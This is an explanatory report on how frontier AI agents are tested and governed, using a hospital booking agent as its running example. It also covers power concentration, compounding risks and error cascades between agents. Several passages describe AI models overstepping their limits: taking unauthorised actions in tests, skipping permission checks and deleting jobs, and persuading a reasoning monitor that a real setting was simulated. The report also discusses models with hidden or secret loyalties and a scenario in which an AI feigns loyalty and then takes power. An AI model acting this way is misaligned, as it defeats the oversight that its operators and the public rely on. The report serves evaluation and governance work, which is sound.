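The incidents show that even a test that runs for a day or more can have a narrow scope. The testers scored the models only on whether they could solve an exercise, so the most important results turned up in the logs afterwards. Anthropic's instructions for the four exercises didn't specify which systems were in bounds. Its tests before release had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real, so they gave no warning of behaviour this severe.

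A secure test environment would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, as the company points out, but it would also have hidden what the models would do if they could. Not every case resulted from a faulty set-up. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test where the institute had deliberately given it access.

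The hospital can build its own version of the missing exercise. In a copy of the booking system, it could give the agent a backlog that includes a job the agent can't finish within its permissions, and see whether the agent stops and reports the problem. The test report should list everything the agent accessed or changed, as well as the jobs it finished.

### How long testers get

Outside testers often get less than the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests as a minimum for most risks. In late July, shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began, some testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks before a model's release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Testers also often share one connection to the model and quickly hit its usage limits.

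A tester with only a few days can complete few long runs. The runs in a METR time-horizon evaluation should take about a day, but METR needs one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious results. To collect the 30,000 clean hours in the earlier example in 20 business days, a tester would have to run about 45 copies of the agent around the clock for the full four weeks. Doing it in five days would take 250 copies, which a shared connection is unlikely to support.

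An evaluation can also be independent and early but not cover behavior over long tasks. METR examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and published its observations in November (METR, 2026). They are useful for judging the risk from the model's ability to do AI research, but a buyer who hears that "METR tested it before release" might wrongly assume that someone had checked how the model behaves during a weekend-long task.

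### Use inside the developer

OpenAI's tests in July involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. An assessment that starts when a company prepares a product for sale would have missed the prototype. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues in the Axios article that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training.

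Schemes differ in how they cover models that have not been released. The lighter evaluations that the EU Code requires can take place during training, but a prototype that never goes on the market may never need a Model Report. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models depends on how much access and autonomy the models have, so it can apply to a model that only employees use.

Outsiders have also begun to assess what happens inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. The assessment was also about the pace of research, which can be assessed without counting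 how often a company's agents overstep their permissions.

Such a count would also help buyers. Employees who use an agent for months before its release produce the long runs that tests lack. Through the vendor, the hospital can ask the model's maker how many hours of unattended internal work it has monitored, how long the longest runs were, and what went wrong in them.

### Staged access and narrower permissions

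If a developer can't afford adequate long tests, it can expand use gradually. OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to selected partners first. If a hundred partners each run an agent for 300 hours, they provide 30,000 hours of realistic testing, as long as someone monitors the use and the partners report problems. The partners bear the risk in the meantime, so they should know they are part of the test. They may also be more careful than later customers, which would make the agent look safer than it will be in general use.

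Limits on permissions instead reduce the damage when something goes wrong. An agent that can draft a cancellation but not send it may make the same mistakes, but a clerk can still catch them. Time limits help if each run starts with a fresh memory and the full instructions, because every hour then resembles the hours that the vendor tested, and a person can check the work between runs. Shorter runs alone don't lower the total risk if the rate of harm is constant, so a 100-hour job divided into 100 one-hour runs still has a 63% risk.

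The objection is that these limits remove much of the benefit. A hospital that needs a clerk to approve every action gains little from an autonomous agent, and a clerk with 500 requests to review will start approving them without reading. It makes sense to require approval only for actions that staff can't easily undo.

The July incidents also warn against relying on limits alone, since OpenAI had designed its test environment to keep the models in. Developers have therefore added monitoring. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's new tools alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. An agent that takes ten seconds to cancel an appointment could cancel 180 in half an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company's own system, which blocks a suspicious action before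 it runs. This suits irreversible actions better. Monitors can also fail. Anthropic tried a new monitor on the Mythos 5 run that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, and it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

The hospital could therefore start the agent on one ward, limit it to writing drafts in one-hour runs, and lengthen the runs as it completes more hours without problems. Rules that exist only in the agent's instructions may be lost during a long run, so the hospital should build the most important limits into the booking system. The software would then reject any cancellation that a member of staff hasn't approved.

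## Checking whether AI concentrates power

The hospital can limit its agent because it controls the booking system. It has no such control over the company that makes the model, whose executives may be able to use more capable versions with fewer safeguards. Concentration of power can come about in very different ways:

- A few suppliers dominate the market for AI, and everyone else has to accept their prices and rules.
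- A small group seizes power by using AI for work that used to require the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers.
- The public slowly loses influence as AI replaces the human labour and judgement that companies and governments have always needed.

Sales figures could reveal market dominance, but they would be little help in detecting a planned seizure of power, which could happen in a competitive market, or a gradual loss of influence, which could happen without anyone planning it.

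### Why testing the model isn't enough

Suppose two governments use the same model. In one country, thousands of organisations can use its full abilities, and several outside bodies monitor them. In the other, only the head of state can use its full abilities. The model would get the same scores in both countries, though the danger is greater in the second. Even a good score for reliably following instructions can be ambiguous, because that reliability is useful both to a hospital and to someone who plans to give illegal instructions.

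Testers can ask a model to help with a coup and see whether it refuses. But *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that developers also keep versions with few safeguards for their own research, so a refusal by the released version doesn't show what insiders can do with the others. Misuse can also look like ordinary, lawful work, such as lobbying, and become recognisable only over many sessions.

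Developers usually want to find a dangerous fault before their customers do. But if the danger is that a chief executive will misuse the model, that executive may also decide who tests it, which version the testers get and what the company publishes. The EU Code names concentration of power only as an example and doesn't require anyone to look beyond the model.

### Measuring market dominance

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares. If four companies have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is

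40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny suppliers scores close to 0. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, here about 3.3.

The 2023 merger guidelines of the US competition agencies classify a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points, though the companies can try to rebut this. A merger of companies with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab*, so if the two smallest companies in the example merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. The European Commission's 2004 guidelines are slightly more lenient and treat a merger above 2,000 as unlikely to be a problem if it adds fewer than 150 points, barring special circumstances. A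 score of 3,000 is not illegal in itself under either set of guidelines. A company may have won its 40% by making the best model, and authorities use the index mainly to decide which mergers need a closer look.

The result also depends on what the shares measure. If the four companies rent all their computing from two cloud providers that split the business equally, the index for computing is 5,000. A regulator who counted only revenue would miss the companies' reliance on those two providers.

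Shares of the whole market can also obscure how few companies make the most capable models. Davidson and colleagues noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge. They estimated that the cost of developing a leading model was growing 2.5-fold each year, while the computing needed to match a given level of performance was falling to a third. At these rates, that cost would rise about 16-fold over three years, but matching today's best model would then take only 1/27 of the computing. Many companies could therefore sell good models even as fewer could afford to build the best ones.

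There is some evidence against this. In one dataset of the most expensive models, Davidson and colleagues found four developers between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty since. They still expect the number to shrink, partly because a company that automates AI research could quickly get far ahead of its rivals. In that case, an annual index could be out of date before regulators publish it.

### Taking power without human cooperation

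The index treats each company as a single unit, so its value is the same whether a company answers to thousands of people or to one. Davidson and colleagues are more concerned with the people inside. They argue that even dictators depend on soldiers who can refuse to fire, officials who can resign and engineers who can go to the press. AI that could do these people's jobs would remove that check.

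A leader could demand AI that is openly loyal to them. For example, a head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and designers rushing to match a rival country might never decide what the robots should do when an order is illegal.

The loyalty could also be hidden. A model has a *secret loyalty* if it advances the interests of a particular person or organisation without its users' knowledge. If AI systems did most of a company's research, its chief executive could order them to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation could then build it into the next, until secretly loyal models ran military equipment.

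A few people might also keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computer systems. Exclusive access would make a hidden loyalty easier to plant, since nobody else would have equally good tools for finding it.

The argument depends on AI surpassing top human experts in these fields, which Davidson and colleagues said was far beyond the systems of April 2025. Open and hidden loyalties become most dangerous only after governments and armies have widely deployed the systems. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, and the report makes no claim about how many leaders would attempt one. The report describes a plausible route to a coup but gives no good basis for estimating its probability.

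Davidson and colleagues also address the objection that a leader couldn't rely on AI that its own developers can't fully control. They reply that a model could appear loyal, help the leader take over and then take power itself. Unreliable AI would then make the coup's outcome worse without necessarily preventing the attempt.

AI developers are showing early signs of needing less human cooperation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), cites Anthropic's figures that AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Senior staff still make the most consequential decisions, which is reassuring if the concern is humans losing control of AI, as it mainly is for Pistillo and colleagues. But if AI replaces everyone below senior staff, nobody may be left to refuse an order or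 report it.

### Auditing for hidden loyalties

Auditors can already practise looking for hidden loyalties. In an exercise at Anthropic, one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams had to identify the objective without knowing how the first team had trained the model. Davidson and colleagues report that the teams that could examine the training data found the objective, while a team that could only send prompts did not. The result suggests that ordinary testing through a chat window is a poor way to find hidden loyalties, although the objective in this exercise wasn't loyalty to a person.

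Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that auditors can use to test their methods. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and doesn't disclose it when asked directly. A developer's auditors could report how many of these behaviours their methods find, which would help readers judge how much to trust an audit that finds nothing.

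*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that people can already train openly available models to have secret loyalties that audits based only on prompts don't detect. It also describes a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behavior may have been an accident of training, but users would have received slanted answers either way.

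Davidson and colleagues recommend giving auditors the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the training code with a record of every change. They also suggest computing a short code from the model's internal numbers immediately after training, to serve as a digital fingerprint. If the fingerprint later differs, someone has altered the model, but a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the model was clean to begin with.

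The hospital can't do this kind of audit, but it can ask whether an outside auditor had access to the training data and whether anyone has changed the model since then.

### Limits on a developer's own leaders

Anthropic's policy addresses part of the problem through its threshold for automated research that could disrupt the "global balance of power". Once a model crosses that threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. It expects this to require internal rules on use, and controls or monitoring that limit anyone's ability to get round them, including the chief executive's.

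This is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow on its own. But if it has clear evidence that it alone has such a model, or soon will, it commits to requiring a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations and to delaying development if necessary. Davidson and colleagues' reasoning implies that a lone leader is especially dangerous, so the commitment covers a case where it is badly needed. However, Anthropic decides for itself whether it has such a lead, and the commitment to delay ends when it no longer believes that it does. These limits may soon matter in practice, since Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has announced it may soon meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

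Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether people or models. Logs of privileged use are probably the most useful evidence an outsider could ask for. They should show who used a model without the usual safeguards, for what purpose and with how much computing power.

People read very little of what such systems record. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's reports that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that staff review about 50. That is one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and at most about one in a million overall. Automated filters choose which transcripts people see, so the small share is less alarming than it looks. But a chief executive who could change the filters or dismiss the reviewers could make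 the logs useless, so someone outside the executive's chain of command needs to hold a copy.

Other parts of the policy leave much to the company's leaders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve each risk report before informing the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it, but Anthropic makes no equivalent promise for complaints about the chief executive. The board does get quarterly updates on all reported breaches.

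Outside review is mandatory if a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company. This check is stronger than most of the others because the reviewers don't work for the company.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Ownership records are easier to examine than logs, at least when a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed to do so on 26 October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through their own company, a single special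 share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

The founders would win a vote by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every other shareholder opposed them. They don't need to own much of the company to do this. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported in August that they held roughly equal, modest stakes. If each of the seven held 2%, for example, they would together own 14% of the company and cast more than half the votes. If their holding company decided by simple majority, four of them could direct all of those votes.

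*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want quick profits, but also gives a small group lasting authority over safety, access and acceptable uses. According to Lichtenberg, the founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

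The trust is the main check on the founders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood on 7 October, before the filing. The trust elected four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so the trust's directors no longer had a majority, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust's founding agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't easily judge how secure its powers are.

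An assessor should examine access permissions as well as voting rights, because voting rights don't determine who can use an unrestricted model. A chief executive with no special shares might be able to order engineers to provide one, and a founder with many votes might have no access.

### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, companies would pay less in wages, and people who lost that income would have less influence as customers.

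Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil revenue, which has less reason to listen to its citizens. Sharing the tax revenue with citizens would solve the problem of income, but would leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Culture could also come to rely less on people as AI produces more of what they read and watch.

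Competition makes the process hard to stop, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. If every AI system involved follows its instructions properly, a safety evaluation might find nothing wrong with any of them, even as people lose the ability to influence the process as a whole.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out the social opposition and conflict that could slow or reverse it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, similarly notes that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

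These are good reasons not to treat the outcome as inevitable. But opposition is most likely to work while people still have leverage, and a strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, and measuring whether people's leverage is already shrinking could help.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. They also suggest monitoring AI's role in lawmaking and the security services. They admit that nobody knows at what point the loss of influence becomes critical. Some familiar statistics, such as labour's share of income, may be slow to show that loss. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents, so labour's share could hold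 steady for a while even as many individuals lose influence.

High figures wouldn't be conclusive either, because people often delegate decisions without losing control of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way to regain their influence. The hospital could test this on a small scale by switching off the assistant on one ward for a week, with extra staff on call, to see whether clinicians can still handle the messages and correct the assistant's past decisions. If they can't, the hospital has lost some of its control over the work, even if every reply was good.

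### Whether safety schemes should cover power

Some of this arguably belongs to competition and constitutional law. Competition authorities can demand sales data and block mergers, and constitutions already govern who commands the army. A safety evaluator has no authority to decide how much power a company or president should have. It would be especially unwise to leave that decision to a scheme in which the large developers influence the body that sets the standards.

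The objection is persuasive for market shares and voting rights, but less so for hidden loyalties, since a court can't act on a loyalty that nobody has found. *AIs with Secret Loyalties* similarly argues that governance, markets and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that hidden ones need technical solutions. Merger rules also don't stop a company from growing on its own. Davidson and colleagues mention, without judging how plausible it is, that an AI monopolist might legally buy up most of a country's resources.

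Another objection is that fewer developers would be easier to oversee. If the 36 staff in the AI Office's evaluation unit divided their time equally among developers, there would be nine people for each of four developers but only three for each of twelve. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single central project could reduce racing between companies, allow more investment in safety and make it harder for foreign adversaries to steal models.

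But they think a single project would make a coup more likely. Nobody outside it would have the expertise to audit its models, and the government and army would depend on one supplier. They recommend avoiding such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Several developers of similar ability could instead check each other's models, and an army could buy its systems from more than one of them. That protection would be weaker than it looked if all the suppliers had used the same company's AI to develop their systems, because a hidden loyalty in that AI could have spread to all those systems.

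## Checking how risks add up and set each other off

The hospital's matrix gives every risk its own row, so testers can complete the table without asking how the risks affect each other. A hospital's many small risks can add up to a large chance that something goes wrong. One failure can also trigger another, as when an outage sends worried patients to an emergency department that is already full. Small harms can slowly use up the spare capacity that people need to cope with a big one.

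### Adding separate risks

Suppose evaluators estimate a 2% chance per year of a serious incident in each of five categories. If the categories are independent, the chance of at least one incident is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

Over ten years at the same rates, the total risk rises to about 64%. An evaluator could reasonably call each yearly risk low but hesitate to say the same of the total.

The assumption of independence hardly affects this sum. However the incidents are linked, the yearly chance of at least one is between 2%, if all five always happen together, and 10%, if no two ever happen in the same year. The links have a much larger effect on the chance that all five happen in the same year, which is about 3 in a billion if they are independent and 2% if they always happen together.

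### When one failure makes another likelier

The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second *given* the first:

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*).

Two events might each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, both happen in 0.01% of years. If the first raises the chance of the second to 20%, both happen in 0.2% of years, which is 20 times as often. Someone who rated the events separately would give each a 1% chance in either case.

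Suppose each event costs $1 billion. The expected cost is $20 million a year whether or not the events are linked, because expected costs add. Now suppose that when both happen, they overwhelm responders and cause another $10 billion of damage. That adds $1 million a year if the events are independent, but $20 million if they are linked, doubling the total to $40 million. A sum of expected damages over separate categories, like the one Anthropic uses to choose its priorities, is therefore too low unless it also includes the damage the harms do in combination.

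### Following a chain with event trees and fault trees

Engineers have two standard ways to work through such links. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and follows it forward. The hospital could build one for an attack on its booking software, with figures invented here to show the method:

1. Choose the first event. Attackers use AI to find a serious flaw in the software, with a 10% chance per year.
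2. List what could still prevent harm, in order of time. The software's maker could fix the flaw before anyone exploits it, the system could keep running despite an attack, and the emergency department could cope with patients who turn up because they can't book or get a reply.
3. Estimate how likely each of these is to fail, given everything that has already gone wrong. Say 30%, 50% and 20%.
4. Multiply along each branch.

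| Outcome | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw fixed in time | 0.10 × 0.70 | 7% |
| No fix in time, but the system keeps running | 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 | 1.5% |
| Outage, but the emergency department copes | 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 | 1.2% |
| Outage, and the emergency department can't cope | 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20 | 0.3% |

The outcomes add up to the original 10%, which is a useful check on the arithmetic.

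The third step is the easiest to get wrong. If other hospitals can take some of the patients, the department might fail to cope with a sudden influx 20% of the time. But neighbouring hospitals may use the same software, which could fail at all of them on the same day. If that raises the figure to 60%, the chance of the worst outcome triples to 0.9%.

A *fault tree* starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. For the emergency department to be overwhelmed during an outage, there must be an outage *and* too little spare capacity. An "and" means multiplying. The outage could come from an attack *or* from a faulty update, and for independent causes an "or" means adding them and subtracting the overlap. The attack branch gives a 1.5% chance of an outage. If a faulty update has a 2% chance of causing one, the total is

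0.015 + 0.02 − 0.015 × 0.02 ≈ 3.5%,

and multiplying by the 20% chance of too little capacity gives 0.7%. That is more than twice the event tree's 0.3%, because the event tree covered only outages that begin with an attack. The method has its own international standard, IEC 61025, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) lists among its references.

Multiplying the probabilities of two failures gives the wrong chance of both happening if they share a cause. If a booking system and its backup run in the same data centre, one power cut can take out both, however reliable each looks alone. The same problem arises when one AI model checks another and both make the same mistakes.

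Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* describes a real chain of this kind at Anthropic. An employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The task involved starting more agents, and old instructions let those agents skip permission checks. An agent then deleted several other jobs, apparently by accident, which is how the company noticed. A reviewer might have tolerated the missing monitoring, the skipped checks or the sensitive access on its own, but the danger came from having all three at once.

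### A risk model with numbers in it

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each estimates yearly economic damage from four factors:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

A little help on every factor compounds. If AI raised each by 20%, the damage would roughly double, since 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07.

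To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers divided it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Experts judged how likely each step was to succeed if the previous one had. Where an attacker could choose between techniques, the model combined their probabilities with the same "or" formula as a fault tree, which assumes that the techniques succeed or fail independently.

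The experts also estimated how each factor would change if an AI could solve a particular task from one of two hacking benchmarks. For a scenario about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, with ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. A computer then drew random values from the experts' ranges many times to produce a spread of possible damage. Each draw took all its values from one expert, so that if the expert was pessimistic about everything, the draw used pessimistic values throughout.

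In the models, the best AI at the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, though the uncertainty was large. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some gave narrow ranges even when their best guesses were far from everyone else's. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so the models' estimates for those steps were extrapolations.

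Nine experts couldn't supply the thousands of estimates that all nine scenarios needed, so Murray and colleagues also used a language model to simulate five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, an error in one changes the total by the same proportion. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Comparing the estimates is probably more useful, for example to see which step of an attack AI helps most.

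### Errors that spread between agents

Failures can also spread through conversation between agents. Suppose the hospital has one agent that reads messages, another that checks records and a third that books appointments. If the first misreads a patient's allergy, the others may treat the mistake as a fact. Li and colleagues warn that tests of single agents can't predict such cascades. They cite a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which identifies seven risk factors specific to multi-agent systems.

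Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in teams of agents and tracked how many came to rely on it. They describe the spread much as one might describe an infection. If *sᵢ* is the chance that agent *i* currently relies on the claim, its chance in the next round is

(1 − *δ*)*sᵢ* + (1 − *sᵢ*) × [1 − the product of (1 − *βsⱼ*) over every agent *j* whose messages it reads].

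Here *β* is the chance that one agent passes the claim to another in a round, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops it, for instance by correcting itself. In teams without a central agent, the best fit was *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025. An agent that reads three others that rely on the claim would have a 1 − 0.63³ ≈ 75% chance of adopting it in the next round and, once it had, a 2.5% chance per round of dropping it.

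The fitted share of agents relying on the claim at the end was 100% in teams organised around a central agent, 98% in teams without one, 92% in layered teams, and 82% in layered teams whose members also exchanged messages within a layer. Xie and colleagues then added software that traces where each claim came from and intervenes when an unsupported one starts to spread. In at least 89% of runs, the software kept the team from ending up with the error.

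*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) had agents refine each other's answers in chains of three, and a score for unsupported or incorrect claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. This seems to contradict Xie and colleagues' result, but the two are compatible because Jamshidi and colleagues measured the general level of error, while Xie and colleagues followed one particular claim. A chain of agents could remove four mistakes out of ten and still pass on the wrong allergy. Xie and colleagues also observed that teams filter out unrelated errors fairly well, and that problems start when agents keep reusing the same text.

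*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies similar causes. Agents reason from each other's output, repetition makes a claim look better supported, and memory stores the claim for later. The hospital can test for this by planting a false but harmless detail in one agent's output and counting how many later messages and records depend on it. It should repeat the test after a day, because a false entry in a shared record can outlast the conversation that produced it.

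### Harm that wears down the response

An event tree needs a first event, and some harms don't have an obvious one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Kasirzadeh compares this to the frog in slowly heating water.

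A small calculation shows why the early stages are easy to miss. Suppose an emergency department can take 50 extra patients, and the yearly chance of a surge of more than *x* patients is e^(−*x*/10). The yearly chance of being overwhelmed is then 0.7%. If the department loses room for five patients, perhaps because staff who rely on the assistant have become slower at sorting messages by hand, the chance rises to 1.1%. Hardly anyone would report that as an incident. After four such losses, the chance is 5%, about seven times the original, although no patient has yet been harmed. When a surge does overwhelm the department, investigators will probably blame the surge rather than the lost capacity.

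One weakness of the accumulative account is that almost any disaster looks like the end of a slow build-up once it has happened. Societies also repair themselves, and a hospital that has had a bad outage often buys a better backup. Testing the account requires measuring the ability to recover over time. The hospital could record how many messages its staff can handle in an hour without the assistant, and how long the wards take to return to normal after an outage. If those figures hold steady for several years, the account doesn't fit this hospital.

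### How Anthropic's Risk Reports combine categories

Anthropic's Risk Reports are a rare public example of a developer moving from separate risks to an overall judgement. Anthropic says they "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the main ratings are in words. In February 2026, it rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty.

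Anthropic judged that risk was low in each category and that the benefits of continued development therefore outweighed the risks, since it kept the company in a position to do useful work. It didn't estimate the combined chance of a catastrophe across the categories. If "low" meant 2% for each of four independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 7.8%. But the four risks aren't independent. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage because it could make the other catastrophes more likely, and to AI research because it could produce further risks.

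The section on acceleration dynamics comes closest to an account of how risks set each other off. Competitors can train their models on the output of Anthropic's, learn from leaks, or raise more money because Anthropic has shown that powerful models sell. They might then build models with the same dangers and weaker safeguards. Anthropic could keep its own risks low in every category and still raise risk worldwide. The company says it isn't obvious whether acceleration makes things worse overall, because acceleration leaves less time for research and regulation but may also preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. Anthropic calls acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" and leaves the ratings as they are.

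The August report kept this structure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It is less clear whether the rating for automated research changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says it stayed at "low". The February table lists it as "very low", but Anthropic calls all four risks "low" in its summary beneath the table. It is hard to add risks up using a scale that leaves careful readers unsure whether a rating has changed.

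Anthropic also revised a February rating. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report: 11 months without bio classifiers*, explains that filters to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. According to Mowshowitz, the filters were off because a label marked the traffic as internal, and Anthropic worried most that it might have made similar mistakes elsewhere. The same kind of labelling error could switch off safeguards against several risks, which is a reason not to treat the categories as independent.

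Much of the argument about misaligned models depends on the claim that models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Like checker models that share a source of error, the claims could therefore fail together far more often than their separate chances suggest.

Outside reviewers have assessed the reports one category at a time. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February conclusion on automated research was not adequately supported, partly because it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August section on misaligned models using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review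 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. None of these reviewers set out to check how the separate ratings led to the overall judgement.

### The danger of invented numbers

In August, Anthropic did put figures on one chain, the development and use of a novel weapon. According to Mowshowitz, each threat actor has a 1–10% chance of trying, each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5–20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per actor. About ten actors would produce the total range Mowshowitz reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold spread.

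Mowshowitz thinks several of the figures are far too low, and points out that an actor who expects to succeed is more likely to try. If AI doubled the chance of success, and that doubled the number of attempts, the risk would quadruple. An evaluator who adjusted only one of these two figures would underestimate the risk by half.

Critics can reasonably object that joint estimates are mostly guesses, which look like measurements once they are in a spreadsheet. The problem grows quickly with the number of risks. Five categories form 26 combinations of two or more, including ten pairs, and hardly any have a track record. Murray and colleagues found that even one scenario took experts weeks or months.

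A company that rates each risk alone and goes from "low in every category" to "low overall" is still guessing that the links between risks are weak. It hasn't written that guess down where anyone could dispute it. Murray and colleagues argue similarly for publishing uncertain figures, because experts can then see exactly where they disagree.

An evaluator can also avoid most of the guessing by working out how strong a link would have to be to change a decision. Suppose the hospital would pay for a second triage team if the yearly chance of an outage together with an overwhelmed emergency department were above 0.1%. If an outage has a 1% chance per year, the hospital would pay for the team if an outage would overwhelm the department more than one time in ten. Drills can provide some evidence about that. If the department fails to cope in the first drill, a figure well below 10% becomes hard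 to defend. By the rule of three, it would take about 30 successful drills to rule out a figure above 10%, and those drills would have to be as hard as a real outage.

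## Turning a gap into a governance question

The hospital's matrix now has several empty or weakly filled cells, but nobody outside the hospital has any reason to fill them. To get them filled, the hospital has to turn a complaint such as "Nobody tests for shared mistakes" into a *governance question*, an open question about who decides, measures, discloses, acts on or answers for a risk, and send it to someone who can answer.

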